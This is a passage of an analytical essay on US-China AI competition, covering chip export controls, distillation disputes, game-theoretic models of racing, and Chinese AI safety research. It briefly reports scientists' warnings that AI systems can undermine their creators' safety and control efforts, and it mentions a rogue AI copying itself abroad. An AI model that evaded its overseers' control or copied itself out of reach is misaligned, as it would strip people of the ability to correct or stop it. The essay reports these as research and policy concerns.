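Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, is a better test of the chip controls than V3 because it came almost three years after the United States banned the H800. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) records that Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July 2026 and released the weights ten days later. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active at a time. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that it came second to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on one test of office work. Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, so customers were not choosing K3 merely because it was cheap.

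If the controls were meant to keep Chinese companies away from the frontier, K3 shows that they failed, but it doesn't show that China can manage without American chips. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, writes that Moonshot and DeepSeek still appear to reserve Nvidia hardware for their most important training runs. Large Chinese companies also increasingly buy Nvidia's export-controlled B300 chips directly, according to a Chinese press report from June summarised in ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026). To the extent that Chinese models rely on such purchases, their success is evidence that the controls are weakly enforced.

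The best open-weight models are Chinese and remain some months behind the best closed ones. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said leading Chinese models were only months behind. In late November Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put the possible lag at up to nine months, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation. That is longer than David Sacks's earlier estimate of three to six months, though such figures depend heavily on which models and tests one compares.

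Chinese chips are improving, but more for running models than for training them. Liang told investors that DeepSeek had about 16,000 Huawei accelerators, which he considered equal to 4,000 of Nvidia's recent chips. Cunningham finds this four-to-one ratio reasonable for running models, but puts Nvidia's advantage in training at eight or ten to one. DeepSeek could plausibly use Huawei's chips to serve its users and do much of its post-training, but it is unknown whether it pre-trained its V4 model on them.

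The strongest evidence for self-reliance is an announcement by Meituan, a food delivery company, that it had trained a 1.6-trillion-parameter model on more than 50,000 domestic accelerators. Cunningham considers this technically feasible, but the model performs well below the frontier. He estimates that a training run the size of K3's would take about 49 days on 50,000 of Huawei's newest chips, and could in theory take five days on the same number of Nvidia's GB300s.

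China also has far fewer chips than the United States. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimate from satellite images and public documents that it has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. In *Huawei Horinger*, their research group, Epoch AI, puts the site's capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, up from 41,000 in May. The comparison with Colossus 2 covers only two sites, and China could make up some of the difference with many smaller data centres. But Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce only about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia.

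The H200 offer looks very large next to these numbers. If ten companies each bought 75,000 chips, they would have 750,000 in total. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so that is roughly nine times Horinger's capacity. The Council on Foreign Relations has published the corresponding American argument that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. If that's right, the controls are denying China something it badly needs.

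The controls have also given Chinese chipmakers a sheltered market. The Fudan researchers report that domestic products made up more than 41 percent of AI accelerator shipments in China in 2025. Jin and colleagues found that around major American policy events, the rate at which Chinese developers copied open language-model code to work on rose by 0.143 copies per repository per week, against 0.012 for American developers. They also found that Chinese research shifted after 2022 towards techniques that save computing power. These findings are correlations, and DeepSeek would have had reasons to economise anyway, but they fit the idea that the controls changed what Chinese engineers worked on.

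The evidence supports Beijing's argument that the controls haven't stopped Chinese AI and Washington's argument that they have had an effect. It doesn't support the stronger Chinese claim that the controls have backfired. That would mean Chinese AI is better off than if Chinese companies had been able to buy all the Nvidia chips they wanted, and Liang plainly doesn't think so.

### Cai Cuihong's more careful version

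In *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), an interviewer from the nationalist site Guancha.cn suggested to Cai Cuihong, an American studies professor at Fudan, that American pressure might make China's AI industry stronger. Cai agreed that K3 showed the chip restrictions had failed to keep Chinese models from approaching the frontier, but said that any boost from the pressure "is not automatic". Cai expects higher costs at first, then a push towards domestic substitutes, and only after a long time perhaps a leap in capability. In Cai's view, the pressure could entrench the gap if Chinese companies merely duplicate one another's work or make poor substitutes.

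Cai also distinguishes the aims of three American administrations. In Trump's first term, officials tried to keep technology from particular Chinese firms. Biden's officials tried to control every input to a frontier model, from chip design to memory. In Trump's second term, officials also want other countries to adopt American technology. In Cai's view, banning Chinese models could backfire in a way the chip controls have not, because it would shift the competition from closed models, where China is chasing the United States, to open ecosystems, where China is strong.

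This argument is more useful than the official line because Cai names conditions under which the pressure would work. Cai also lists China's weaknesses, including advanced chips, high-bandwidth memory, specialist talent and the trust of foreign customers. The prediction about open ecosystems is harder to check, and it supports the American policy that would suit China best.

### The distillation dispute

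In 2026 the argument moved from chips to copying through distillation, which here means sending a rival's model large numbers of prompts and training another model on the answers. In February Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of conducting 16 million exchanges with its Claude model through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (Defense One, 2026). OpenAI made similar accusations against DeepSeek that month.

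At a guessed 2,000 tokens each, the 16 million exchanges would total 32 billion tokens, or about 0.2 percent of the text on which DeepSeek pre-trained V3. That is too little to replace pre-training, but it could matter a great deal in post-training, where a fairly small number of good examples can teach a model to reason or write code.

On 23 April the White House science office took up the charge in a memorandum by its director, Michael Kratsios, who wrote that foreign entities, mainly based in China, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. The next day China's foreign ministry called the claims "utterly groundless" and told Washington to stop its "technological coercion", according to CGTN's *China urges US to stop technological coercion, says spokesperson* (2026). The public evidence for the American claims was still thin. Just Security's *From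 Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which favours sanctions, concedes that the debate had relied on disclosures by the companies whose models were targeted, and that nobody had shown publicly how central distillation was to any Chinese developer.

After K3 appeared, senior American officials called for investigations and raised the possibility of sanctions. The commerce ministry replied on 27 July that this was a "typical form of AI hegemony", in the words of Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop threatening sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026). It argued that Chinese models are released at nearly the same time as American ones and that some lead, for example in front-end coding (building the parts of software that users see). The release dates are weak evidence of original work, because a company can distil a rival's model soon after its launch. A lead in a field is better evidence of original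 work there, because it is hard to overtake a model just by imitating it, though it doesn't rule out distillation elsewhere.

American accusations became much more specific on 8 September, when the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* lists DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies wrote that distillation was the "core, not merely a supplement" of how these firms develop AI, and described false accounts, resellers that strip out identifying data, and prompts designed to extract a model's hidden reasoning. They alleged that Moonshot had distilled 18 American models, including Fable 5, for its Kimi series, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. They were more cautious about the Chinese state,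 saying it was "likely" aware of the campaigns.

The agencies also objected that DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure excludes the cost of data obtained through distillation. That is fair as accounting, but the agencies date the distillation campaigns from late 2024, and DeepSeek released V3 that December after almost two months of pre-training. The campaigns may therefore have contributed more to R1 and later models than to V3.

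China replied the next day. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the commerce ministry calls distillation a common and neutral technique, says that American companies have disclosed distilling Chinese models, and accuses Washington of seeking a "computing power monopoly". The ministry also threatens "resolute countermeasures" if the United States acts against Chinese firms. Mao credited China's progress to self-reliance and openness. The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* notes that she did not address the allegations against particular companies, and that the companies had not publicly rebutted them either.

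The commerce ministry is right that distillation is ordinary. DeepSeek openly used it between its own models, and the American agencies acknowledge legitimate uses. But the agencies object to getting the data through fake accounts, against the seller's terms. An American company that distils an open-weight Chinese model usually has a licence to use it, so pointing to such companies doesn't answer the charge. Getting round a geographic block, however, is weaker evidence of distillation than it sounds, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't sell access in China and even ordinary users there need a proxy. It suggests distillation only when it comes with the volume and coordination that the agencies describe.

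Breaking a contract is also different from stealing, and it isn't clear that distillation is illegal. American developers face lawsuits for training on books and articles without permission, which supports the charge of double standards but not the claim that the accusations of copying are groundless.

### China's own technology restrictions

China also withholds technology when it has the stronger position. In August 2020, while Trump was trying to force the sale of TikTok's American business, Beijing added recommendation algorithms like TikTok's to its list of technologies that need government approval for export. In 2025 it did the same with some techniques for making battery materials. The battery restrictions protect an industry in which China leads, so they are harder for officials to describe as retaliation than the gallium ban of December 2024, which came a day after new American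 controls.

Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) refers to public reports that Beijing was also considering export restrictions on advanced Chinese AI models. The heads of Chinese AI companies who met its researchers in Shanghai said they had felt no government pressure to close their models, so Beijing may not impose any restrictions. If it did, it would deny other countries the kind of access that it tells Washington to give China. Cai's interview contains a milder idea, "tiered openness", under which Chinese developers would share some technologies freely and protect their core achievements.

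## What Chinese scholars and Concordia AI argue

On 30 April 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders chaired a public meeting on Capitol Hill about AI's risks to humanity's survival. Two of the four speakers came from Beijing: Xue Lan, dean of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, and Zeng Yi, who runs an AI safety institute. When Sanders asked how countries could cooperate despite their rivalry, Xue said they first had to change the "inaccurate narrative" that the United States and China are in an AI race. The transcript is in the Institute for AI International Governance's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026).

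### Xue Lan and Xiao Qian on the race narrative

Xue argued that the real competition is between companies, over who can offer better models at less risk to society. Many of the leading companies are now American or Chinese, but he said a disruptive invention could bring companies from other countries to the front. He also argued that safety is a shared interest: "If one country is not safe, all of us are not safe." He suggested joint work on safety standards, safety technology and emergency protocols.

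Xue's point about companies is only half right. OpenAI competes with Anthropic as well as with DeepSeek, but governments decide which chips these companies may buy. His point about inventions is a reason to doubt that any lead is permanent, but there can still be a race if a newcomer might win it. It is also hard to reconcile with his remark to People's Daily that perhaps only China and the United States have the resources to build the largest models. The shared interest in safety is his best argument because it holds whether or not there is a race.

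In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao Qian, vice-dean of the same institute, argues that the race framing is itself dangerous. Xiao says the framing hides how much both countries depend on the same supply chains, researchers and open-source code, rewards speed over safety, and makes sharing information politically sensitive. Xiao worries most about a cycle of mistrust in which each side takes the other's precautions for hostile moves. For example, officials who already expect hostility and have little time to check might mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack and retaliate.

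The mechanism is plausible, though Xiao gives no actual example of it. The framing's effect is also hard to separate from other sources of mistrust. Spying and the dispute over Taiwan would make officials suspicious even if nobody talked about a race.

Xiao proposes small steps rather than a grand bargain: technical exchanges on safety testing, exercises that simulate AI failures, agreed terminology and a way to communicate about incidents. The two governments agreed on an incident channel in September 2026, although Trump said after the summit that he still meant to outpace China (Lee, 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*). So modest cooperation seems possible even while one side keeps talking about a race.

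### When is racing rational?

Babic and Wong (2026), two scholars at the University of Hong Kong, use game theory to argue for cooperation in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*. They compare the situation to a stag hunt, a story from Rousseau in which hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but each can catch a rabbit alone. The hunters' best choice depends on what they expect the others to do. It is a Nash equilibrium for all of them to hunt the stag or for all of them to chase rabbits, meaning that no hunter can do better by changing course alone, but the stag is better for everyone. In AI, the stag represents both preventing dangerous mistakes and profiting from trade.

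Babic and Wong argue that AI is unlike a race because many people can use the same model without using it up. But two countries can run the same open model and still care a great deal about which of them has the stronger army, so this doesn't settle which game they are playing. That depends on how much each country gains or loses from each outcome, and Babic and Wong give no figures for that. They contrast the stag hunt with chicken, in which two drivers race towards a cliff and the first to swerve loses, but they don't discuss the prisoner's dilemma, which is a harder case for their argument.

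The numbers below are purely illustrative. The American payoff comes first in each pair, and "restrain" means accepting shared limits on AI development.

| What the two countries do | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 4, 4 | 4, 4 |
| US restrains, China races | 0, 3 | 0, 5 |
| US races, China restrains | 3, 0 | 5, 0 |
| Both race | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

The two games differ only in what a country gets by racing while the other holds back. In the prisoner's dilemma it gets 5, which is more than the 4 it would get from mutual restraint. Racing is then the better choice whatever the other country does, because 5 beats 4 and 2 beats 0. So both countries race and get 2 each, although they could have had 4 each. In the stag hunt a lone racer gets only 3, so a country that trusts the other to hold back should hold back too.

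Suppose the United States believes there is a probability *p* that China will restrain itself. Restraint is then worth 4*p* to the United States on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2, so restraint is better only if *p* is more than two-thirds. Racing can therefore be rational even in a stag hunt, if the two countries are suspicious enough of each other. Xiao's argument matters most here, because hostile talk could lower *p* until neither country is willing to cooperate. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, trust doesn't help, and the two countries would need inspections and penalties that make cheating less attractive.

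The game therefore depends on whether winning alone is better than mutual restraint. People who expect the first country with AGI to gain a decisive advantage think it is, but the risk of losing control of AI could change the answer. Suppose a country that races alone gets 5 if it keeps control of its AI and 0 if it loses control, which happens with probability *q*. Its average payoff is 5(1 − *q*), which falls below the 4 it would get from mutual restraint once *q* exceeds 20 percent. With these numbers, a government that believed the risk was higher than that would be in a stag hunt, while one that thought it negligible would be in a prisoner's dilemma. Restraint makes sense to both governments only if both believe in the danger, so it matters whether Chinese scientists take it seriously.

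### Andrew Yao and the International Dialogues on AI Safety

Andrew Yao of Tsinghua does take it seriously. He is the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize. *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* (Jin, 2025) reports Yao's view that AGI is arriving faster than expected and that AI lacks the theoretical guarantees of traditional algorithms. For example, a programmer can prove that a sorting algorithm will order a list correctly, but nobody can prove that a large language model will do what its makers want.

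In October 2023 Yao helped found the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), with Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin. At the July 2025 dialogue in Shanghai, Yao, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and others signed a statement about AI deception. They wrote that some systems already show the "capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". According to the dialogues' page *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, which includes the statement, the scientists presented it to senior Chinese officials and technology executives.

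The fifth dialogue took place at the Royal Society in London on 17–19 April 2026, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). This time the scientists were mainly concerned with attackers. In their statement, as summarised in Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), they expected groups with little technical skill to acquire some of the cyberattack capabilities of states within a year. They thought biological misuse would follow soon after, and asked states to treat both as a common threat. Governments may find it easier to agree on these threats than on loss of control, since neither Washington nor Beijing wants criminals to have such tools.

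Yao did not discuss the American race framing in the 2025 interview, and the two statements are joint texts, so they don't show his own view of it. His warnings don't show it either, because someone who fears losing control of AI might want all countries to slow down, or might want their own country to lead so that it can set the safety standards.

Yao and Xue also belong to the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which presents itself as China's version of the government AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it as a network of existing institutions, launched in February 2025 on the sidelines of the Paris summit. Its listed address and phone number are at Tsinghua. At the time of the study, its main job was to represent China abroad, and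 it did not seem set up to test models itself, though some of its members tested them. The researchers think its experts appear sincerely worried about catastrophic risks, but that the government probably backs it mostly to gain a place in international discussions.

These scholars form a small circle. The steering committee for *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) includes Yao, Xue, Zhang Ya-Qin and Brian Tse of Concordia AI, alongside Bengio and Russell. A long list of joint statements can therefore lead readers to overestimate how many Chinese experts support them.

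### How Concordia AI measures Chinese safety work

Concordia AI has gathered the broadest evidence from outside this circle. In *AI Policy in China*, a talk about its work, Kwan Yee Ng calls it a "social enterprise" focused on AI safety and governance. Its *State of AI Safety in China* reports cover government policy, technical research, China's international positions, expert and public opinion, and company practice. For these reports, Concordia AI sorts policies by how binding they are, from regulations to voluntary standards, and counts Chinese papers on "frontier AI safety", which covers the risks of the most advanced models.

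In *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), Concordia counted nearly 15 AI safety papers a month and identified 11 key research groups. The count included work on making language models forget dangerous knowledge, on biological and chemical misuse, and on testing models for signs of power-seeking. The total depends partly on how Concordia's staff decide which papers qualify.

The newest edition came out on 14 July 2026. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) gives its main figures:

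- 57 papers in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025;
- 28 key research groups, 20 of them at universities;
- a share of roughly one paper in ten with an author from Shanghai AI Lab.

That is a rise of almost 60 percent in ten months, and nearly four times the monthly average in the 2024 edition. However, that earlier figure was a six-month average, while April 2026 is a single month that may have been unusually busy. AI research as a whole also grew quickly, so the share of Chinese researchers working on safety may have grown much less than the number of papers.

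Concordia has an interest in showing foreigners that China takes AI safety seriously, because its work depends on contacts between the two sides. But it also publishes less flattering findings. Its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported in May 2026 that tests of frontier models showed better safeguards against misuse but no progress on loss of control. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

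### Will China restrain itself?

Americans who oppose AI rules often say that China doesn't care about safety and will never slow down. *Nathan Goes to China* (2026), an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, calls this the "but China" argument and says it ends about half of all American debates on AI policy. Concordia's evidence refutes the claim that nobody in China cares about safety, but it is much weaker evidence that China would accept slower progress.

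Academic papers are a poor measure of restraint because most of the people who write them don't build the leading models. Twenty of Concordia's 28 groups are at universities, while companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba decide what to train and when to release it, and they can ignore the papers.

More worrying is how little Chinese companies publish about their own safety testing. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis, covering 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released since 2021. The researchers could match published safety results to only 31 of these models, and only nine had results published at or before launch. The companies may have tested more models privately. The count also goes back to 2021, when few people expected such tests, and includes no American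 companies for comparison. Even so, outsiders have little basis for the trust in Chinese companies' safety work that a stag hunt requires.

Counting policies has a different problem. A new Chinese rule on AI safety may do nothing about the risks that worry Yao, because the Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*) means both "safety" and "security". For the Chinese government, AI safety includes preventing AI from producing politically unwelcome text. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns that parts of this official view are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". Even "loss of control" is ambiguous. In DigiChina's forum, Rebecca Arcesati points to a party journal essay, published the day before Xi's July speech, in which the term seemed to cover preserving human judgement and power.

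The government's priorities may be shifting. *AI Safety in China #24*, one of Concordia's briefs, reports that a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of AGI but gave it medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. A later brief, *AI Safety in China #26*, reports that China's main AI standards body set up a working group on AI safety. By September 2026, Concordia was reporting that the AI regulator had flagged loss of control and biological risks.

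Public attitudes may slow that shift. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) says doomsday warnings seem remote to many people in China, and suggests that Beijing might respond to a rogue AI by shutting it down and cutting off the internet. That would not help much if the system had already copied itself abroad.

Chinese regulators also prefer a light touch with companies. Xue told Sanders that they try to act quickly, even if their rules have gaps, and avoid heavy punishment where a nudge may work, unless there is clear danger to the public. Xue calls this "agile governance". It suits a technology that changes every few months, but it leaves companies a lot of freedom until the danger is clear, which might be too late to prevent a loss of control.

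Concordia noted in September that developers had released the Chinese model GLM-5.3 in stages, and in October that Moonshot had curbed Kimi's ability to carry out cyberattacks. These steps are modest, but they are the best kind of evidence of restraint because the companies gave up time or capability.

Nobody knows whether China would slow down if the United States did. Lee writes that China's foreign ministry dismissed American AI leaders' proposals for a slowdown as "fearmongering", which supports the Americans who doubt that it would. But Trump rejected a slowdown too, so Beijing has never had to respond to an offer of a joint slowdown from the US government. As in the stag hunt, each government can cite the other's behaviour as a reason not to cooperate.

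### Is the race a fiction?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, makes the most developed argument that the race is largely an American invention. In April 2026, he and three co-authors published a paper on technology actors as "power brokers" in the "AI Race". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites that paper to explain how the narrative took hold in the United States.

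Ó hÉigeartaigh's account of American lobbying helps explain why the race framing spread, but the framing may have become more accurate over time. China had no leading language models in 2017, and its situation then is weak evidence about 2026, after years of chip controls and the success of DeepSeek and Kimi.

Some of the evidence against the word "fiction" comes from Chinese leaders. In early 2025 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned the World Economic Forum about what would happen "if we allow this reckless competition among countries to continue". The American research institute MIRI quotes him in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo that collects signs of Chinese willingness to cooperate. Ding was asking for restraint, but he evidently thought that countries were already competing recklessly.

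Xiao's more recent writing also presents the two countries as rivals. In a China Daily article, which Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) republished as *Beyond the AI race* (2026), Xiao describes "two competing visions" of AI, one as a strategic asset and the other as a global public good, and credits China with the second. Yet Concordia's brief of 29 October 2026 covers new Chinese export controls on AI. The controls are "not the end of open weight", according to the headline, but a government that restricts exports of its AI is also treating it as a strategic asset.

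There is much less evidence that China is racing to superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, written in October 2026, concludes that China "does not yet appear bent" on doing so. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that Chinese developers are racing in other ways, partly because of constraints on the industry and partly because of what Beijing wants. This seems closer to the truth than calling the race a fiction, since the two countries are competing, though their governments are not necessarily pursuing the same goal.

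Xue described a long-term competition in a speech published in Chinese on 30 July 2026, three months after he had rejected the race narrative in Washington. In the translation in *Xue Lan on AI Governance* (Xue 2026), he cited "some scholars" as saying that the next stage will be a contest of technologies, industrial ecosystems and social systems. Those that combine computing power, data rules, adaptable organisations and public trust will gain "a genuine advantage in this long-term competition". He called building such a system a foundation for China's move from "technology follower" to "shaper".

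The speech doesn't flatly contradict what he told Sanders, because a long competition doesn't have to have a finish line or a single winner. But in Washington he had described a contest between companies, while data rules and public trust are largely matters for countries. He was much more willing to talk about national advantage in front of a Chinese audience.

In the same speech, Xue makes a better argument against the race to AGI than the one he gave in Washington. He compares today's language models to the engines of early cars. Cars changed society only after Ford made them affordable and governments built roads and wrote traffic laws. Similarly, he says, AI can read medical images well, but hospitals still have to decide who is responsible for a mistake. If that is right, the country that builds the best model first may gain little until its institutions adapt, and winning the race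 is by itself worth less than American officials think.

The comparison works well for hospitals and trucks but less well for AI research. At Concordia's forum in Shanghai that July, Xue and other speakers discussed recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. This can happen inside the company that owns the model and doesn't require new roads or public trust. A lead gained that way could therefore grow quickly while the rest of society was still adapting.
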